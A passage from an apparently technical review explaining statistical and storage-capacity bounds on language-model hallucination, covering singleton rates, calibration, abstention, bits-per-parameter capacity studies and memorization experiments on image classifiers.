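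The bound is weak for birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so R is 1/364. Even with perfect regularity, 300R is 0.82, so the lower bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, for any singleton rate below 82%. The 300R term is this large because the bound must hold with 99% confidence. On average, the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass minus miscalibration minus 2R, and 2R is only 0.55 percentage points.

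The bound also applies to each kind of fact separately. Most published articles are listed in several places, such as reference lists and authors' CVs, so the singleton rate for citations should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that fabricated citations may have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

### A model that meets the bound

Kalai and Vempala also show that no proof could raise the bound much above the singleton rate. They describe an algorithm that memorizes every statement in the training data and computes the singleton rate. It then generates randomly chosen unseen statements at that rate. The rest of the time, it repeats memorized statements, each equally often.

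For the ten birthday statements, the model would give 14% of its output to each of the five memorized birthdays and the other 30% to unseen combinations of people and dates. It would be a poor model of language, because it would mention a private citizen as often as Einstein. But it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because memorized birthdays make up about 70% of both its output and the source. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate, and with 99% confidence its miscalibration is at most 7.3/√n.

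### Generating compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues derive a similar bound from a more general argument, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They compare generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that generates text can also be used to judge statements, so if judging is hard, the model must make errors when it generates.

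Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge's test is an even mixture. Half of the statements come from the source and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The first theorem in the *Nature* paper is:

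model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

Miscalibration has a simpler definition here, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source's text above it.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The judge accepts every false statement above it. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to the judge's error rate, because false statements make up half of the test. The model generates each one with probability above 1/|E|, so each adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

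Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects every valid statement. If these statements make up 20% of the source's text, they add 10% to the judge's error rate. A calibrated model must also produce 20% of its output from below the threshold. Valid statements can make up very little of that output, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so errors from below the threshold make up at least 20% − |V|/|E| of the model's total output. If the model is not calibrated, this lower bound falls by the amount of the miscalibration. Adding the results for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

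Suppose the source mentions 1,000 people equally often. The model has memorized 800 of their birthdays and, for each of the other 200 people, spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each memorized birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold. Each date for the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, which is below it. The judge's only mistakes are therefore rejecting those 200 people's true birthdays, which make up 10% of its test. The model is calibrated, since 80% of both its output and the source's text lies above the threshold. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

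The proof holds whatever makes judging hard, so it also covers a model that is too simple for its task. For example, a model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind".

### Questions, answers and "I don't know"

People usually get facts from a model by asking questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues cover both in the third theorem of the *Nature* paper. Each training example is now a question with a response, which is either the one correct answer or "I don't know". The correct answers are random and unrelated, as birthdays are, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples N. With 99% probability, any training method gives a model for which:

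error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, the model has no information about which answer is correct. We can therefore imagine drawing that answer at random after training. Suppose the judge accepts 10 of the 365 possible dates for some person. It rejects the true date with probability 355/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability 10/365. These add up to 1, so on an even mixture of true and wrong dates it errs half the time, however many dates it accepts. The judge's error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

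Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated method that memorizes every answer and guesses on the remaining questions. Its error rate is at most the singleton rate times 364/365, plus 13/√N. For a calibrated model and a 20% singleton rate, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Error rate of any calibrated model is at least | Error rate of the memorizing method is at most |
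|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | 0 (bound is empty) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound is uninformative below about 330,000 examples and still weak at a million because the proof has large constants, not because small datasets make models more truthful. If we apply the theorem to birthdays alone, N is the number of birthday examples, which may be a tiny part of a large corpus. The term subtracted for the number of wrong answers, 2/m, is only 0.55 percentage points at 99% confidence, compared with 82 in the earlier bound.

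For yes-or-no questions, m is 1 and the bound is always vacuous. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for questions with C choices, one correct answer and no option to abstain. The model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the judge's error rate at some threshold. If the judge does no better than a coin flip, the bound equals 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing. The bound has no miscalibration term, so miscalibration does not lower it for a model that has to answer.

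### What the singleton count measures

In Feldman's theorem, the number of singletons determines how much accuracy a model gains by memorizing them, and in the bounds above, the same number is used to estimate how much is missing from the data. Ignoring the singletons in the Zipf example lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and about 17% of new questions were about items that weren't in the data.

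The table applies these figures to four models, assuming 365 possible answers and a source that never says "I don't know".

| What the model retains | What it does on other questions | False answers | "I don't know" | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the data | Guesses | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except singletons | Guesses | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything in the data | Abstains | 0% | 17% | 17% |
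| Everything except singletons | Abstains | 0% | 25% | 25% |

By Feldman's measure, the first and third models are about equally accurate. Among the models that guess, memorizing the singletons prevents about a third of the falsehoods, and it doesn't cause the others. The remaining 17% arise because facts are missing and the model still states facts as often as the source does.

### Models that never err

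In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on Kalai's March 2026 MIT lecture about this work, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the first *Nature* theorem to two models that make no errors. The first always outputs "I don't know". That response is the only one above the threshold, and it makes up all of the model's output but little of the source's text. The miscalibration is therefore close to 1, and the bound drops to about zero. The second model is a perfect copy of the source, so it is calibrated. The judge built from it makes almost no mistakes, so the bound is again about zero. But Kalai and colleagues point out that learning such a copy would take a prohibitive amount of data.

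A model could also state only the facts it knows. In the example with 1,000 people, all of its output would then be about the 800 known birthdays, compared with only 80% of the source's text. This 20-point difference is miscalibration, and subtracting it brings the lower bound on the model's rate of false statements to zero.

Pretraining pushes models away from this solution. It minimizes the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the source's text. Let M be the share of the model's output above the threshold and S the source's share. If we multiply every probability above the threshold by 1 + a and rescale the total to 1, the loss changes by:

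ln(1 + aM) − S ln(1 + a) ≈ a(M − S) for small a

If M and S differ, a small adjustment in the right direction will lower the loss. Suppose known birthdays make up 95% of a model's output but only 80% of the source's, and the other 5% of the model's output is guesses about other people. Cutting the probabilities of the known birthdays by a tenth, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the loss by about 0.016. It also raises the share of guesses, almost all of which are false, from 5% to 5.5%.

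A calibrated model can output "I don't know", but only as often as the people who wrote its source text did. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows the person's birthday, so the training data may contain few admissions of not knowing, even though the model will often lack the answer.

The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but makes it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining because they give no credit for "I don't know", and they have tested other scoring rules.

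### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues more broadly that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof uses diagonalization, which here means listing all such models, pairing each with a different input, and defining the correct answer to that input as something other than the model's output. Every model is then wrong at least once. A stronger version defines the correct answers so that each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

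A model can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. It could fail on one input of every length while the chance of meeting any of those inputs stayed below one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger worst-case result, in which every model errs on infinitely many inputs for the same set of correct answers, but it argues that such errors need not matter in practice. Diagonalization also explains little about wrong birthdays, since a finite table of names and dates is easy to compute. A model gets a date wrong because it never saw the entry.

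A system that always abstains never gives a false answer, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how many questions a system can answer with a guarantee of being right. Its cases come from mathematical logic. For a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no program that always responds with "yes", "no" or an abstention can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the two groups, and logicians have proved that none exists. A program that always responds and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some sentences that the theory settles. Simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, do not have this obstacle. Imamura notes that such worst-case theorems do not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

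A more direct challenge is whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that it isn't, as long as the model keeps making new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement outside its training data. Under sparsity and the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they show that, with probability at least 1 − q:

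hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − R/q)

With R = 1/364 and 90% confidence, at least 97% of the new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this setting, the only way for a model to avoid hallucination entirely is to never go beyond its training data.

Das and Srivastava's bound also fixes a weakness in the earlier work, because it does not depend on the size of the dataset. Kalai and Vempala's main bound assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, the amount subtracted from the bound grows with the dataset, and with R = 1/364 the bound guarantees nothing after a few hundred statements. It therefore leaves open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. But to restate their own bound in terms of missing mass, Das and Srivastava have to divide the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the largest possible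 number of facts. With a million possible facts, the guaranteed rate is less than a millionth of the missing mass, which is too small to be of practical use.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges found that models that produced new text more often also hallucinated more often. But the judges only decided whether the text could be a review, so the experiment tested plausibility more than truth.

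Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that models inevitably state falsehoods. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no false statements if its database were correct, but it would leave most questions unanswered. OpenAI's summary of the paper also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

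### Copies, misprints and the questions people ask

Real training data break several of the assumptions behind the bounds. The Good–Turing step needs independent draws, but web text is full of copies. If a developer duplicated every document, no statement would be a singleton, but the data would still omit the same facts. Removing repeated statements inflates the singleton rate. Reducing the ten birthday statements to one per person leaves five, all singletons, so the rate rises from 30% to 100% while the missing mass stays the same. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the missing mass only if the sample is close to independent. Miao and Kearns have since tested the bound in simulations.

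The bounds are probably too low because they assume error-free data. A model will also repeat misprints it has memorized, in addition to inventing dates for people it never saw. But Kalai and Vempala warn that other features of real text, such as documents that contain several facts, might reduce hallucination below their bound.

Like Feldman's theorem, the third *Nature* theorem assumes that questions cover topics in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the proportions differ. That seems right if obscure people make up a larger share of users' questions than of the training data, but if users mostly ask about celebrities, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

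### Facts that other facts make likely

The regularity assumption fails most clearly for facts that aren't arbitrary. A model may never have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn the rule that makes it true. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts of this kind. Some facts are neither arbitrary nor fixed by a rule. If a person has eaten a tuna sandwich at the same café every Tuesday for a year, a model has good reason to expect another one next week.

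*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. It defines a discovery as a true statement that was absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never make one. The paper therefore adds a frontier of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle, each true with a probability between α and β. For every false frontier statement it makes, a model then makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries on average. If α and β are both one half, that is one discovery per false frontier statement.

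The singleton rate limits discoveries as well as falsehoods, because both come from the part of the output that goes beyond the data. For a calibrated model with a large dataset, and under an extra condition that the model doesn't give frontier statements the same probabilities as memorized ones, the bounds are approximately:

α(1 − ρ) × singleton rate ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β × singleton rate

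Here ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With a 20% singleton rate, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 6% of the output would be discoveries. Birthdays have no useful frontier, because every date is about equally likely, and nearly all new statements about them are false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% in training sets of 10,000 examples, then checked whether the models could recover materials that were added to a public database later. Discoveries rose with the singleton rate in both models, and also rose in a second task, editing DNA sequences. When gpt-oss-20b proposed materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, discoveries and false proposals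 rose together, as the theory predicts.

A higher singleton rate usually means more varied data, which alone could explain the result. To rule this out, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples each, all covering the same 5,000 chemical systems (combinations of elements). Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate, but not when the researchers trained the model on the same examples three or five times, which made it less calibrated at high singleton rates.

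These experiments test the bounds only indirectly. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a chemical system as a singleton if it appeared once, but the models had to predict a particular material, and one system can contain several. They also counted any proposal that differed from the recorded material as false, even if it met the requirements, so some of these proposals may have been valid.

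## Limited storage and the confident errors it produces

A model can also get a fact wrong after seeing it in training. Its weights hold a finite amount of information, and if the facts need more than that, it can't store them all exactly. It might then forget some facts, become less sure of all of them, or accept some falsehoods as true. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that under a standard training penalty, accepting falsehoods makes the best use of limited storage.

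### Facts as a membership test

Guo and Li consider a fixed universe of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a name with a date. A random set of n claims is true, and all of them appear in the training data. Every other claim counts as false. Under this closed-world assumption, no true claim is missing from training, so the unseen truths that the singleton bound depends on don't exist. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Because the true claims follow no pattern, the model can score claims accurately only by memorizing which ones are true.

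Checking whether an item is on a list is called membership testing. A common tool for this is the Bloom filter, which stores the list in less space than the list itself would take. It always returns "yes" for items on the list and usually returns "no" for other items, but occasionally returns "yes" for one of them by mistake. When the list is a tiny part of all possible items, any filter that makes this mistake on a fraction ε of the other items needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per listed item. An error rate of 1 in 1,024 therefore takes at least ten bits per listed item.

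Guo and Li extend this result from yes-or-no answers to scores. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. As facts become very rare among plausible claims, the storage needed is:

bits per fact = minimum of KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N), where KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂[μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the average error on facts and on non-facts within chosen limits. No method can use less storage than this amount, and some come arbitrarily close to it.

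We can see where the formula comes from by imagining a model with randomly set weights that accepts a share ε of all claims. The chance that it accepts all n facts is εⁿ, so we would need to try about 1/εⁿ settings of the weights to find one that does. Specifying which setting worked takes n log₂(1/ε) bits. When the scores aren't just yes or no, KL divergence replaces log₂(1/ε).

### Why forgetting costs more than accepting falsehoods

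The penalty is log-loss, which for a score of x is −ln x on a true claim and −ln(1 − x) on a false one. Guo and Li prove that the best scoring for a given amount of storage gives every fact the same score, x*. It also gives x* to a share q of the non-facts and 0 to the rest. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of storage per fact, so the amount of storage alone determines q.

A model gains nothing by giving falsehoods middling scores. If a false claim has a score that no fact ever gets, that score is enough to distinguish it from facts, so lowering it to 0 takes no extra storage and removes the penalty. The only falsehoods left with a positive score are those the model can't distinguish from facts, and they get the same score as the facts.

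Forgetting facts raises the loss sharply because log-loss heavily penalizes a low score on a true claim. With ten bits per fact and x* = 0.9, the average penalty is 0.105 on facts and about 0.0022 on non-facts. If the model instead used all its storage for half of the facts, at about 20 bits each, it would accept almost no falsehoods, but the forgotten facts would get the same score as the many rejected claims. Keeping the penalty on non-facts at 0.0022 would require that score to be about 0.0022, which gives a penalty of 6.1 on each forgotten fact. The average penalty across all facts would then be about 3, nearly thirty times as high as before.

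The theorem fixes q, the share of falsehoods that look like facts. Their score depends on how the training loss weighs facts against non-facts. If q is 1/1,024 and the loss weighs the two groups equally, the best score for facts and the falsehoods that look like them is 99.9%. If the loss instead weighs claims by how common they are, and one claim in a thousand is true, the best score is about 51%. A model that expressed 51% confidence in these claims would be reporting its uncertainty honestly.

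### Tests on small and pretrained models

To test the theory, Guo and Li used 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to tell these strings from all others. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters (weights). Most non-facts scored near 0, but some scored as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. This overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were close together. The scores contained only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made.

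Guo and Li also varied the weight of facts in the loss from a quarter to eight times the weight of non-facts. Weighting facts more heavily improved recall, the share of facts the model accepts, but it also sharply increased hallucinations and reduced the information stored per fact. They therefore advise that training emphasize rejecting non-facts.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes. The information in the scores was 14 to 22% above the minimum for both kinds of number, so pretraining did not measurably improve the trade-off between storage and error.

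These models learned from labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. The experiments therefore show that trained networks can come close to the optimum when the task matches the theory, but not how much hallucination in deployed models comes from limited storage.

### The trade-off between recall and false acceptance

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a bound for any cut-off score above which a model accepts a claim as true. Let α be the recall, β the share of false claims accepted, and R the information in the scores per fact, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the limit of many facts that are very rare among plausible claims:

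β ≥ exp(−[R + h(α)]/α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

At full recall, α = 1 and h(α) = 0, so β is at least e^−R. Each extra bit per fact can at best halve the false-acceptance rate. Accepting fewer facts leaves more storage for each one, and h(α) reflects a further saving when the model is free to choose which facts to forget. With ten bits per fact, or 6.93 nats, the bound is:

| Share of facts accepted | Share of falsehoods accepted is at least |
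|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,170 |
| 70% | 1 in 47,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million |

If a million of a billion plausible claims are true, and a model stores ten bits per truth and recalls every truth, the formula gives 999 million/1,024, or about 976,000 falsehoods accepted, roughly one for every truth. These numbers are made up, because nobody knows how many plausible claims a real model has to reject.

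The formula also assumes that truths are far rarer than one in a thousand. Guo and Li's more exact version for finite universes lowers the minimum in this example to about 520,000. Under it, 11.4 bits per truth would be enough to eliminate every error. Even with ten bits per truth, the best method could accept about 90% of the truths and no falsehoods.

With a trillion plausible claims, a model that accepted every truth would also accept about 976 million falsehoods. Storing the million truths exactly would take 21.4 bits each. For any fixed number of plausible claims, exact storage takes a finite number of bits. Guo and Li conclude that no finite amount of storage can eliminate false acceptances unless the model rejects everything, but this holds only as the number of claims grows without limit.

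### Competition between rules and facts

Real knowledge also includes rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that knows how family relations work can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Xu and colleagues call the two starting facts atomic and the derived one composite. They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

stored information = rules + atomic facts + traces of the sample

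A trace is information about which facts happened to be in the training data, beyond what is true in the world. For example, a model that knows the rule and both atomic facts can deduce that Carol is Alice's grandmother, so it doesn't need to remember whether its training data mentioned this. If it does remember, that memory is a trace. A stored birthday, by contrast, is knowledge of the world, even if it came from a single obituary.

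Rules can save space because one rule replaces many composite facts, but storing the rules themselves leaves less room for atomic facts. If a model stores C nats in total, then at full recall of n₁ atomic facts:

β ≥ exp(−[C − C_rule − C_gen]/n₁)

C_rule is the least information needed to recover the rules with a given reliability. C_gen is the least trace information that could explain the model's generalization gap. Suppose a model has ten million bits for one million atomic facts, or ten bits per fact. If rules take three million bits and traces take one million, six bits per fact remain, and the minimum false-acceptance rate rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 64.

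Xu and colleagues looked for this competition by training transformers to predict the last item in facts such as "Alice, father, Bob". They kept the atomic facts fixed and varied the number of composite facts. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false atomic claims at an intermediate mix, while larger models were less sensitive to the mix. They also compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules with the same number of training facts. Models of a given size accepted more false claims when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer.

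These results fit the theory, but the experiments did not measure the three kinds of information directly. The cut-off was the lowest score of any true fact, so one badly learned fact could greatly increase the number of false acceptances.

### How much a parameter can store

Several groups have measured how much a model can store by training on invented data with a known information content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models from scratch and calculated the fewest bits that could account for each model's accuracy. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, models stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to 1 bit.

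In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random 64-token sequences, which contained 704 bits each and had no pattern to learn. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in describing the data. As they added data, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not store data.

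In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a set. The sets contained 45 to 49,920 random triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". The required width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts and was 19 for the largest set.

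This seems to contradict the other studies, which found that storage grows in proportion to model size, because Basareh and colleagues gave each person or place its own token. The table that holds one list of numbers per token therefore grew with the data, from 25% of the parameters in the smallest case to 99% in the largest. With all parameters counted, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

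| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 presentations per fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 presentations per fact | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, up to 40,000 presentations | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Guo and Li | Random strings, small models trained from scratch | About 2 |
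| Guo and Li | Random numbers and ISBNs, fine-tuning | 0.17 to 0.27 per trainable parameter |

All of these experiments repeated each fact many times. They measure how much a model can store after that repetition, which is very different from how well it retains a birthday that appeared once in its training data.

### Why a large model may have little room for rare facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The model could store 1.4 billion arbitrary facts at 10 bits each, so storage might not seem to be a problem.

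But the training data are much larger than the model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of that text. Text is highly compressible, so the real gap is smaller, but the model still can't keep everything. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorized individual passages less and learned more general patterns.

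Guo and Li argue that a model's storage usually goes to general patterns first. Grammar helps predict almost every sentence, while a private citizen's birthday helps with very few, so learning grammar reduces the training loss far more. Regularization also discourages a model from storing details of particular examples. Both arguments are plausible, but Guo and Li did not measure how much storage large models use for random facts.

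Irrelevant text can reduce that share further. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special marker, like a website's name, to the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. The models learned to prioritize the marked text without instruction.

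Estimates of the model size needed to memorize real collections of facts therefore depend heavily on the length of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues' results kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so a smaller model might be enough with longer training.

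### Facts outside the closed world

The closed-world assumption strengthens the result in one way, since the model accepts false statements even when it has seen every true one. But the assumption excludes true facts the model never saw, which cause the errors in Kalai and Vempala's bound.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, include both causes. Suppose there are N questions with K equally likely answers each, and a model sees the answers to M of them and stores B bits in total. If it must answer every question, then:

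error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

Here δ(r) is the lowest possible error on seen facts when the model stores r bits for each. The second term is the error from guessing on unseen facts. If the model stores only half of the 8.5 bits that each birthday takes, even the best method gets about 39% of the seen birthdays wrong. For a model that has seen 800 of 1,000 people's birthdays, the overall error is then at least 51%, compared with 20% if it could store all 800 in full.

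An ideal learner need not get worse as it sees more facts, because it can ignore some and store the rest. Errors increase when every new fact has to share the same space. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another pretrained model, on invented facts. As they added more facts without adding trainable parameters, the model made more errors on the facts it had seen.

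Both theories also treat all facts alike. In practice, a model can store Einstein's birthday more reliably than a private citizen's, and users will never ask about most plausible falsehoods. The share of falsehoods a model accepts can therefore differ greatly from the share of wrong answers its users receive.

### What this means for thresholds and abstention

If a model's scores are the best possible under log-loss, having it answer only when its score is above some threshold can't separate facts from the falsehoods that look like them. Any threshold low enough to accept even one fact also accepts all of those falsehoods.

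Real scores are less tidy, so raising the threshold can still remove some errors. But it also rejects some facts, and the information in the scores limits how good this trade-off can be. A more elaborate check has the same limit if it uses only the model's own stored information.

To abstain on every question whose answer it hasn't stored, as in the earlier proofs, a model needs a way to identify exactly which facts it has. A database provides this automatically, but a model has to encode it in its weights.

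Suppose a model stores the birthdays of a million people out of a billion possible names. Recording which people those are takes 11.4 bits per person, more than the 8.5 bits for the date itself. Wang and colleagues omit this overhead from their main bound and show that including it leaves less storage for the answers.

If the model has less storage, it will sometimes mistake a person it never saw for one it knows. If it checked all 365 dates for such a person, accepted each false date with a probability of 1/1,024, and abstained only when it accepted none, it would give an invented birthday about 30% of the time, even though it could say "I don't know".

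More storage per fact would reduce these errors. Developers could provide it by fine-tuning on the facts that matter, removing other facts from the training data, or letting the model look facts up in an external source. They could also accept lower recall. In the table above, giving up half of the facts lowers the minimum false-acceptance rate about 4,000-fold. To approach that reduction, a model has to store fewer facts, each more precisely, which log-loss discourages. Raising the threshold after training isn't enough, because it doesn't change what the model has stored.

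## Experiments that withhold examples or teach invented facts

The proofs describe ideal learners, so they don't show how much real networks gain from rare examples or how those networks come to state falsehoods. Researchers can study both questions by controlling the training data. They can leave out chosen examples and measure how much worse the network performs, or they can add invented facts and know exactly how often each one appeared.

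### Retraining image classifiers without chosen examples

Feldman's theorem assigns an error penalty, τ₁, to each rare example that a learner fails to fit, but the number of such examples in a real dataset has to be measured. The direct method is to retrain a network many times without each example in turn. For 50,000 images, estimating every memorization score to within about 0.1 this way would take about 5 million training runs.

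Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only a few thousand networks. They trained each one on a random 70% of the data, so any given image was in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest. This let them use the same networks to score every image. With 4,000 networks, an image's score is the share of the roughly 2,800 networks trained on it that label it correctly, minus the share of the other 1,200 that do. Comparing the same two groups on a test image gives the training image's influence on that test image. If 60% of the networks trained on one photograph of a heron label a certain test heron correctly, and 30% of the other networks do, the influence is 0.30.

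The experiments used three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The digits vary little, and the networks memorized few of them. But about 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and clearly mislabelled ones, as the theorem predicts for a learner that can't tell them apart.

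Feldman and Zhang then removed the high-scoring images, which made up 32% of ImageNet, and retrained. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed a random 32%. This small difference isn't a clean contrast between memorized images and the rest, because the random 32% includes about a third of the memorized images. The memorized set also includes mislabelled images, which presumably contribute little. Feldman and Zhang explain the difference by saying that most randomly chosen images are easy, and the network does as well without them.

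More specifically, the theorem predicts that a lone training example of a rare kind should help with test examples of the same kind and little else. To check this, "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" looks for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image has a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
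|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in at least one pair | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, they retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the data. Over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 matched test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so almost all of the benefit of the removed images was on the test images they matched.

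The 2.54-point drop in accuracy may be a high estimate. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or shots from one photo session, which are there because of how people happened to assemble the collection. They make up less than a fifth of the pairs, but CIFAR-100 has many of them. Feldman and Zhang also picked the training images by their effect on this particular test set. On a fresh test set, different training images would have matches, and removing the original ones would probably reduce accuracy less. Removing an image also does more than prevent memorization, because a network that sees an image without memorizing its label can still learn general features from it.

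Arpit and colleagues had concluded that memorization isn't necessary, because regularization made networks worse at fitting random labels but barely lowered their accuracy on real ones. Feldman and Zhang reply that even the regularized networks memorized a large share of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. So the experiment didn't include a network that had stopped memorizing.

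They also tested where in the network memorization happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization had happened in the earlier layers, which place an unusual photograph near ordinary members of its class. Retraining the last layer would therefore do little to remove it.

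### When memorization does harm

Other researchers find that memorization makes models worse. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, list much of this work, including *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) and studies of logic, mathematics and coding. They note that developers have limited training to one or two passes over the data for this reason.

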